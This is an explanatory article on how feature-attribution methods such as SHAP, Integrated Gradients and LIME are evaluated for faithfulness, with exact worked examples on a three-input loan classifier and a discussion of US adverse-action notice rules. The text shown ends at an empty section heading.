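# How feature-attribution explanations of machine-learning models are evaluated, and what can be proved about them

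## What a feature attribution is and why it is hard to check

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of an input to a machine-learning model. Each number is meant to measure how much that part contributed to one particular output. The model is usually a classifier, a function f that assigns an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) to a class, such as "horse" or "loan refused". The components of x are its features. They can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review, or the fields of a loan application.

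An attribution explains the model score s(x), a real number underlying the class that a classifier reports for an input x. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to the predicted class, or the logit, the raw value from which the model computes that probability. The attribution is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), in which a positive φᵢ counts feature i as evidence for the predicted class and a negative φᵢ counts it as evidence against. For images, software usually displays the vector as a heat map over the picture. Some users want to know only which features are important, not their values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls such a set of features a rationale. The most common way to get one is to take the k features with the highest attributions.

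People use attributions as evidence of why a model behaved as it did. A developer who trusts a wrong attribution repairs the wrong part of the model, and a clinician who trusts one may accept a diagnosis based on medically irrelevant evidence. The legal requirements are clearest for credit. As Shanklin and colleagues describe, a US lender that refuses an application must send the applicant the principal reasons, which must reflect the actual basis of the decision, even if a machine-learning model made it.

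### How the main methods get their numbers

The simplest method is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) measures a pixel's importance by the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. The derivative measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, so it is a poor guide to importance where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the method gives x no importance, even though x is the only input.

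Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′: a reference input with a neutral score, such as an all-black image. The method moves from x′ to x in a straight line and accumulates the gradients on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

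SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), treats features as players in a game and divides the model's output among them using the Shapley value, a rule from the 1950s for sharing a joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. With more than a handful of features, there are too many orders to go through, so the paper's Kernel SHAP method estimates the values by a weighted linear regression on a sample of feature subsets.

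*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which also fits a linear model. LIME switches off random groups of words or image patches, records the classifier's output each time, and gives more weight to samples closer to the original input. The linear model is limited to a few features, and its coefficients are the attribution.

Occlusion needs no fitting. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A large drop indicates that the covered region is important. In one image, covering a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it changed the predicted class to "tennis ball".

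Two further methods use the internal structure of a neural network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each responding to one kind of visual pattern. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 × 14 cells for the networks in the paper. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that works backwards from the output score. Each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that feed it, typically in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels.

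Integrated Gradients and SHAP obey a bookkeeping rule, the sum-to-output axiom, which the literature calls completeness:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = s(x) − s(x′)

For SHAP, the term s(x′) is the model's average output when no feature is known. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the score itself, so its baseline value is zero. Plain gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM are not guaranteed to satisfy the axiom, and Lundberg and Lee show that LIME can also violate it under its usual settings. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says the axiom gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, so a value of 0.2 means that the feature contributed 0.2 to the score's rise above its baseline. This matters most when someone uses the score as a quantity, for instance to set an insurance premium.

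The axiom fixes only the total. Bach and colleagues point out that one can divide a linear classifier's score among the inputs so that every input gets the same sign as the prediction. The attributions then add up to the score, but every input that counted against the decision appears to have supported it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does on the input, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many papers confused the two or never said which they were measuring. They thought this was dangerous, and gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation.

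*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers trained on the same public collection of photographs. About one fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a kind of watermark, in a corner. One classifier, built on an older technique called Fisher vectors, relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened its decision, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected the other classifier, a deep neural network. Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation matched these results, highlighting the corner for the Fisher-vector classifier and the horse and rider for the network.

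Suppose another method had produced the horse-and-rider map for the Fisher-vector classifier too. Most people would prefer it to the map of the corner, but it would be wrong, even though the same map is a fair account of the neural network. Faithfulness is a relation between an attribution and a model, so nobody can judge it from the heat map alone.

Faithfulness is loosely defined. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most work still either describes it informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or equates it with the result of a specific test.

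### Why there is no answer key

One can check a classifier by comparing its answers with labels that people have supplied, but nobody can supply such labels for an attribution. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) call it generally impossible to collect true explanations, because the expert who wrote them would have to understand how the network decides. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model would not need the interpretation. Annotators can draw a box around a horse in an image, but the box records what a person would look at, so comparing an attribution with it measures only plausibility.

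The Ferrari experiment confirmed that a tag matters, which is much less than confirming a separate value for every pixel. It worked because the tag was a single compact object that a researcher could cut out and paste elsewhere, and because a heat map had already highlighted it. A typical input to an image network has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, whose effects combine in ways that no one can trace by hand.

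When a result looks odd, it is hard to tell why. A heat map that highlights a patch of background may accurately describe a model that relies on background, or the attribution method may be wrong. If altering the patch lowers the model's score, the drop may only mean that the altered image is unlike those the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between these explanations, so they designed their method from axioms instead.

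Users also cannot rely on agreement between methods to check an explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). When two rankings conflict, at most one can be correct, if a single correct ranking exists at all.

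### A classifier small enough to work by hand

That last doubt survives even when the model hides nothing. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use a classifier with three yes-or-no inputs as an illustration:

Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃)

We can read Φ as a rule for granting loans. The bank approves if the applicant has a steady income (x₁ = 1) and savings (x₂ = 1), or if the applicant has no other debts (x₃ = 0). The input to explain is x = (1,1,1), an applicant with a steady income, savings and other debts. For this input Φ = 1, so the bank approves.

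Shapley values need a rule for what the model outputs when only some of the features are known. A common choice is to hold the known features at their actual values, draw each of the others as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and take the average of Φ. We write v(S) for this average, where S is the set of known features.

| Known features S | Φ = 1 exactly when | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | x₃ = 0, or all three are 1 | 5/8 |
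| x₁ | x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 0 | 3/4 |
| x₂ | x₁ = 1 or x₃ = 0 | 3/4 |
| x₃ | x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁, x₂ | always | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | x₂ = 1 | 1/2 |
| x₂, x₃ | x₁ = 1 | 1/2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | always | 1 |

Three features can be added in six orders. In the order x₁, x₃, x₂, for example, adding x₁ raises the average from 5/8 to 3/4, adding x₃ lowers it to 1/2, and adding x₂ raises it to 1. In this order, the contributions of x₁, x₃ and x₂ are therefore 1/8, −1/4 and 1/2.

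| Order of arrival | x₁ earns | x₂ earns | x₃ earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | −3/8 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| **Average** | **7/24** | **7/24** | **−5/24** |

The same numbers follow from the general formula, which groups the orders by the set S of features that arrive before feature i:

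φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

For x₁ this gives 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 7/24. The sum-to-output axiom holds because 7/24 + 7/24 − 5/24 = 9/24 = 3/8, which is the actual output 1 minus the average output 5/8. Income and savings count in favour of the loan, and the debts count against it.

Someone could also reasonably say that the debts had no bearing on this decision, because with income and savings in place the bank approves whatever x₃ is. Occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to 0, gives that result. Setting x₁ or x₂ to 0 turns approval into refusal, while setting x₃ to 0 changes nothing, so the attribution is (1, 1, 0). Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline of (0, 0, 0) instead of random draws are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). They add up to 0 because the bank would approve the baseline applicant too.

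All three vectors are correct computations on a one-line model. They differ because they compare the applicant with different alternatives. Methods can still disagree when they use the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ while Shapley values split it equally, and they admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The answer key is therefore missing partly because we don't understand large models well enough and partly because the question is incomplete.

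Practitioners still have to judge attributions, so they use substitute tests. The most familiar test removes the highlighted features and records how far the score falls. How well do such tests separate good attributions from bad ones? Wäldchen and colleagues showed that finding a smallest set of inputs that settles a decision with high probability is computationally infeasible in general. Given this result, what can anyone prove about which inputs mattered?

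## Choosing a criterion: what the explanation is taken to claim

An evaluator has to choose which property to test before choosing a test, because an attribution can match a model's behaviour closely but be too long for anyone to read, or be short and consistent across inputs but wrong.

Seven criteria cover most published tests. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) describes the first six in the table below and counts how many metrics Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, has for each. The seventh needs human participants.

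| Criterion | What the evaluator checks | Metrics in Quantus |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | whether the attribution matches how the model behaves on the input | 9 |
| Stability | whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions | 4 |
| Localisation | whether high attributions fall inside a region of interest | 6 |
| Complexity | how many features share the attribution | 3 |
| Response to randomisation | whether scrambling the model changes the attribution | 2 |
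| Axioms | whether the method obeys stated rules, such as the sum-to-output axiom | 3 |
| Usefulness to people | whether people do a task better with the explanation | none |

An attribution can do well on some of these criteria while carrying no information about the model. For stability, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out, the best possible score goes to a constant, the same list of numbers for every input. Complexity has a similar weakness. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure it by the entropy of the features' shares:

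pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|)

complexity = − Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The result is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and ln d if all d features have equal shares. For the loan classifier's approved applicant (1, 1, 1), who has income, savings and other debts, the Shapley values A = (7/24, 7/24, −5/24) have a complexity of 1.09, just under the maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. The occlusion attribution B = (1, 1, 0) is simpler, with a complexity of 0.69. But (0, 0, 1), which gives all the credit to the applicant's debts, is simpler than both, with a complexity of 0.

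The type of data also limits the choice of criterion. Pereira and colleagues left localisation tests out of their benchmark because table columns have no spatial layout, and they left out randomisation tests because those suit deep networks better. Axioms don't require a benchmark. "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness", for example, is a theorem about the method, as Sarpong and Commey note, so one proof covers every dataset.

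*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) makes finer distinctions, listing twelve properties of explanations. Six concern an explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and the complexity of the features it uses. Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, and context, coherence and controllability concern its user. Here correctness means faithfulness, coherence means plausibility, and completeness means how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, not the completeness axiom.

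### What published work tests

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. Another 58% evaluated their explanations quantitatively, and 22% ran a user study, though fewer than a quarter of those studies involved domain experts. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one of the review's twelve properties, often coherence. Coherence and output-completeness (whether the explanation accounts for the model's output) were measured more often than correctness. This ranking somewhat understates the interest in faithfulness, because Nauta and colleagues counted several tests under output-completeness that other researchers call faithfulness tests.

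More recently, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

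Estimates of how often explanations are tested on people vary widely. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, did so. Its search covered a much larger literature than the other two counts did, but kept only papers that used terms such as "user experiment", so it probably missed some studies. In all three counts, only a minority of papers tested explanations on people.

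Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, most of them feature attribution. The most common check, used by 44%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests only plausibility. About 35% used quantitative metrics, 12% ran user studies, and 24% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 400 metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness. They found no accepted way of choosing among the metrics, and few metrics had a threshold for a good score. They advise anyone in doubt to put faithfulness first, use several complementary metrics, and compare the results with those of a random explanation.

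### Three claims behind one vector

An evaluator who puts faithfulness first must still decide what the attribution should be faithful about. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an attribution alone does not determine what it claims. One person may read the vector as predicting how much the score will change when features change. Another may read it as identifying the features the prediction depends on, or the features that are enough to support it.

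One scheme describes a faithfulness criterion by three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs x′ on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment turns the scores s(x) and s(x′) into a mark for or against the attribution. The aggregation combines those marks into one number, usually by averaging. The scheme covers tests that change only the model's input, not tests that retrain the model.

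Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in this form and sorted them by the claim under test. In the formulas below, x∖S is the input with the features in S removed or replaced, and x_S is the input with only the features in S kept. R is a rationale, which for an attribution means its top k features.

The first claim is that attributions predict changes in the score. Yeh and colleagues test it with infidelity:

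infidelity(φ) = E_I [ ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

Here I is a vector of amounts to subtract from the features, and the evaluator chooses its distribution. The product φ·I = φ₁I₁ + … + φ_dI_d is the drop in the model's output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. A lower score is better.

In this formula, φᵢ is a slope, the change in score per unit of feature i, whereas Integrated Gradients and SHAP give contributions in units of the score. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 per thousand dollars of income and the applicant earns 40 thousand. Income then contributes 0.4 relative to zero income. Using 0.4 as the slope in the formula would predict a drop of 16 when income falls to zero, instead of 0.4. Yeh and colleagues therefore say that slopes and contributions should be compared separately. In the loan example, each feature moves from 1 to 0, so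 the slope and the contribution are equal.

Bhatt and colleagues test the same claim less strictly, with faithfulness correlation. The evaluator fixes a number n, replaces random sets of n features by baseline values, and correlates the summed attributions with the observed drops:

faithfulness correlation(φ) = corr over S with |S| = n of ( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , s(x) − s(x∖S) )

Higher is better. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the result unchanged, while infidelity would change drastically.

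The second claim is that disturbing the named features moves the score. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced comprehensiveness, which measures the drop in the predicted class's probability after the evaluator deletes the rationale:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x∖R)

*OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, has a similar metric called the prediction gap on important features, or PGI. The evaluator adds random noise to the k highest-ranked features, holds the rest fixed, and averages the size of the change:

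PGI_k(φ) = E |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ disturbs the top k features

Higher is better for both metrics, but only comprehensiveness depends on the direction of the change. If removing an applicant's debts raises the approval score from 0.6 to 0.9, comprehensiveness is −0.3, which counts against the explanation that named the debts. The same change adds 0.3 to PGI, which counts in the explanation's favour.

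The third claim is that keeping the named features preserves the score. *ERASER* tests it with sufficiency, and *OpenXAI* with the prediction gap on unimportant features, or PGU:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x_R)

PGU_k(φ) = E |s(x) − s(x″)|, where x″ disturbs every feature outside the top k

Lower scores are better for both sufficiency and PGU. Sufficiency changes the input much more, because the evaluator removes everything except the rationale, while PGU keeps every feature and adds noise to some. The remaining two of the eight criteria track the score as features are progressively removed or inserted, and test the second and third claims respectively.

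### One classifier, two winners

The loan classifier is small enough that we can compute these numbers without sampling. We take s = Φ and remove features by setting them to zero.

| Features set to 0 | Model's output | Actual drop | Drop predicted by A | Drop predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 7/24 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 7/24 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | −5/24 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 1 | 14/24 | 2 |
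| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 2/24 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 2/24 | 1 |

If the evaluator zeroes one feature at a time, A's infidelity is

[ (17/24)² + (17/24)² + (5/24)² ] / 3 = 0.349

B predicts all three drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0 and it wins. If the evaluator zeroes pairs instead, A's infidelity is

[ (5/12)² + (1/12)² + (1/12)² ] / 3 = 0.0625

B is now off by 1 on every pair, so its infidelity is 1, much higher than A's. The model, the applicant, the attributions and the formula are the same in both tests, and only the distribution of I has changed.

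B's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the choice of perturbation can determine which method scores best before any test is run. Yeh and colleagues proved that occlusion has the lowest infidelity for any model when the perturbation zeroes one feature at a time. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when the perturbation makes very small changes to single features. The Shapley value with a zero baseline has the lowest when the perturbation zeroes subsets of features, weighted as in Kernel SHAP, and the attributions must add up to the total change.

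A has no such advantage in either test, because its Shapley values come from random draws rather than zeros. It also isn't the best answer for pairs, since the vector (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) predicts all three pair drops exactly. That vector also has a lower infidelity than A on single features, at 0.25.

Other criteria score A and B the same. Faithfulness correlation is 1 for both, with single features and with pairs, because each attribution's predictions increase linearly with the actual drops. Both have the same top two features, income and savings. Deleting these turns approval into refusal, so comprehensiveness is 1, and keeping only these preserves approval, so sufficiency is 0. PGI and PGU also tie, since they depend only on which features rank highest.

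Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-feature example in which a different attribution does best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The score is 20 when all four features are present. Infidelity is again measured by zeroing one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use the top two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
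|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points, far more than removing any other single feature. Yet the score is only 1 point with features 1 and 2 alone, compared with 7 with features 2 and 3 alone. Feature 1 is valuable mainly in combination with other features, so its importance depends on which others the evaluator leaves in place. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this example, so the conflict does not require an unusual model.

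### Giving reasons for refusing a loan

If the criteria disagree even on toy models, an evaluator needs a reason to prefer one. Shanklin and colleagues look for that reason in what people use the explanation for. Their worked example is the notices that US lenders send to applicants they refuse.

Congress introduced the duty to give reasons in its 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a federal rule, Regulation B, implements it. Under the rule's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation requires no single method for choosing reasons. For example, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people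 at or just above the passing score or of all applicants.

The regulator said in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and removed a separate test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B in 2026, but the notification requirement and the official interpretation remain in effect.

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given for a machine-learning model's credit decision, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. They group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. They then choose a reference profile that the bank would approve and use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. The factors with the largest shares become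 the stated reasons.

This is a method for producing explanations, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it contains an implicit test of faithfulness. For a notice N that names k of the m factors, the procedure ranks notices exactly as this correlation does:

corr over D of ( s(x) − s(x∖D) , |N ∩ D| / k )

Each comparison replaces a group D of factors with their reference values. The first quantity is the resulting drop in the score, and the second is the fraction of the named factors that D contains. The probability of choosing D is proportional to 1 / [ C(m,|D|) · |D| · (m − |D|) ], where C(m,|D|) is the number of groups of that size. The formula is a variant of faithfulness correlation, and the choices of reference profile and group weighting both need to be justified.

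In the loan classifier, the explanation depends heavily on the reference. The bank refuses an applicant with debts and neither income nor savings, (0,0,1). The Shapley shares of the refusal are 1/6 for income, 1/6 for savings and 2/3 for debts if the reference is an approved applicant with income, savings and no debts, (1,1,0). The shares become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 if the reference is an approved applicant with all three, (1,1,1). The principal reason for the refusal therefore changes from debts to income and savings.

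Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting narrows this choice. The notice explains why the applicant was refused rather than approved, so the reference should represent the standard for approval. One of the two examples in the official interpretation uses applicants near the passing score. Congress also wanted the notices to show people where they fell short, which favours a barely approved reference close to the applicant. For the applicant (0,0,1), that would be (0,0,0), the only approved profile one change away, and it makes the debts the sole reason for refusal. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, though Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every input.

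The weighting is harder to justify. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each feature 2, so a notice listing the two largest contributions names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

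Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. If two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Regulation B does not specify how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open, and they do not examine the procedure's assessment and aggregation.

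### Incomplete requirement or unreliable metrics

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, drew a harsher conclusion from the conflicts in 2025, judging that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, the metrics are flawed and better ones are needed. Shanklin and colleagues think that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but that it is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims about that behaviour. In their view, metrics that specify the claim differently can be expected to disagree, and the remedy is to justify one specification for the use at hand.

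The loan example supports them. Every number in it is exact, so measurement error cannot explain why A scores better on one test and B on the other. Infidelity with single features and infidelity with pairs therefore cannot be two noisy measurements of the same quantity.

Some failures look more like plain error. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a model with two inputs that outputs 1 whenever X₁ is above 0 and ignores X₂. At the point (2, 2), an explanation that ranks X₁ first should score higher than one that ranks X₂ first, but PGI does not clearly score it higher. PGI for X₂ is always 0, and PGI for X₁ is the probability that the noise pushes X₁ below 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, that happens about 3 times in 100,000, so a few hundred samples will almost always give a tie. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time.

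One can defend the tie as a correct answer to a narrow question, since small changes to X₁ at that point do not matter. But that is the wrong question for an evaluator who wants to know which input the model uses. At intermediate noise levels, where a crossing is rare but possible, the result depends on which samples happen to be drawn, and no choice of claim justifies that. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of faithfulness correlation may be inaccurate for a similar reason, because it uses only a sample of the possible subsets.

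*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a model's builder can also inflate the scores. The method wraps a text classifier in a procedure that detects inputs with missing words, so that the wrapped classifier can respond to them differently. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's accuracy. LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66, so its lead over random words almost vanished. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, the subtraction is correct but the comparison is at fault, because the wrapped model behaves differently on inputs with missing words. That diagnosis is useful, but the metric is still unreliable for judging a model whose builder wants a good score.

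Both views therefore describe real problems. An evaluator can tell these problems apart by repeating the test with fresh samples while keeping the comparisons, assessment and aggregation fixed. If the ranking of two attributions keeps changing, the estimate is too noisy to use. If the ranking changes only when the evaluator switches from single features to pairs, or from one reference profile to another, more samples will not help, and the evaluator has to decide which comparison fits the purpose.

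## Removing features and watching the score

The most widely used faithfulness test removes features in order of attribution and records how the model's score changes. If the attribution is faithful, the score should drop quickly once the highest-ranked features are gone. Bach and colleagues ran an early version on black-and-white images, flipping pixels from one colour to the other, and the test is still called pixel flipping. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended it to colour photographs.

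The procedure is simple:

1. Compute the attribution for an input x and rank the features from highest to lowest.
2. Put a replacement value, such as black or random noise, in place of the first batch of features.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record the score.
4. Replace the next batch as well, and repeat until no features are left or a chosen limit is reached.
5. Plot the score against the fraction of features removed and compute the area under the curve.
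6. Average the area over many inputs, and do the same for each rival method and for a control ranking that ignores the model, such as a random order.

Samek and colleagues removed squares of 9 × 9 pixels and filled them with random colours. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, repeated the process ten times, and used 5,040 images from each of three collections. They reported the area over the curve, so higher is better:

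AOPC = average over images of [ 1/(L + 1) × Σ_{k=0}^{L} ( s(x) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ]

Here L is the number of steps and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps. In Shanklin and colleagues' scheme, this is comprehensiveness averaged over rationales of increasing size.

The same procedure works on tables and text. Pereira and colleagues replace the columns of a table one by one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) at each of 20 steps.

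### Deletion, insertion and removal order

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two versions of this test that most image papers now report. Deletion sets pixels to zero, highest-ranked first, until the image is black, and a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the ResNet-50 classifier, the paper's own attribution method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

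Insertion restores pixels to a blurred image because restoring them to a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, the classifier may label an oval region on a grey background a balloon. Blur reduces this problem because it has no sharp edges. Deletion uses a plain replacement value instead, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

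One can also remove the lowest-ranked features first, and the score should then stay high for as long as possible. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does this at 128 levels, removing up to 90% of the pixels and replacing them with the average colour.

If both use the same replacement value, insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant features first, but in reverse order. Suppose an image has 100 features. After insertion has restored the top 30, the other 70 are still replaced. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked features from the original gives the same image, so each curve is the other reversed, and the areas under them are equal. Deletion produces different images, because after 30 steps the top 30 features are replaced and the other 70 are intact. Deletion therefore tests whether the model's output depends on the top-ranked features, while insertion tests whether those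 features are sufficient to produce it, and an attribution can pass one test and fail the other.

Papers use the term "deletion" differently. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines it with a formula that removes the least relevant features first, so the deletion area equals 1 minus the insertion area if both use the same replacement. This identity does not hold for deletion as Petsiuk and colleagues defined it.

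*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. The starting point matters because, according to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), the first few steps largely determine both scores. But sharply concentrated heat maps tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out maps tend to do well on insertion, where they add secondary evidence early. Reporting both scores is safer, since the method proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence* leads on deletion and RISE leads on insertion, so the paper's preference for deletion favours its own method.

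### The test on the loan classifier

The loan classifier approves an applicant who has income and savings, or who has no debts. We start from the approved applicant (1, 1, 1) and remove features in two orders: 1, 2, 3 (income, savings, debts) and 3, 1, 2 (debts, income, savings). If the score starts at 1 and is s₁, s₂ and s₃ after the first, second and third removals, the area under the curve is (1/2 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃/2) / 3.

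| Replacement | Scores, order 1, 2, 3 | Area | Scores, order 3, 1, 2 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Ones | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 | 0.52 | 1, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.85 |

When removed features are replaced with zeros or random values, the order 1, 2, 3 has the smaller area and so scores better. When they are replaced with ones, the two orders score the same, because every feature already equals 1 and the replacement changes nothing. Likewise, replacing pixels with black changes nothing where the object in a photograph is already black.

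The zeros cause a subtler problem. The score returns to 1 at the last step, even though the test has by then removed every feature. For this model, a zero in the third position means that the applicant has no debts, not that the information is missing, and having no debts is enough for approval.

### Choosing the settings

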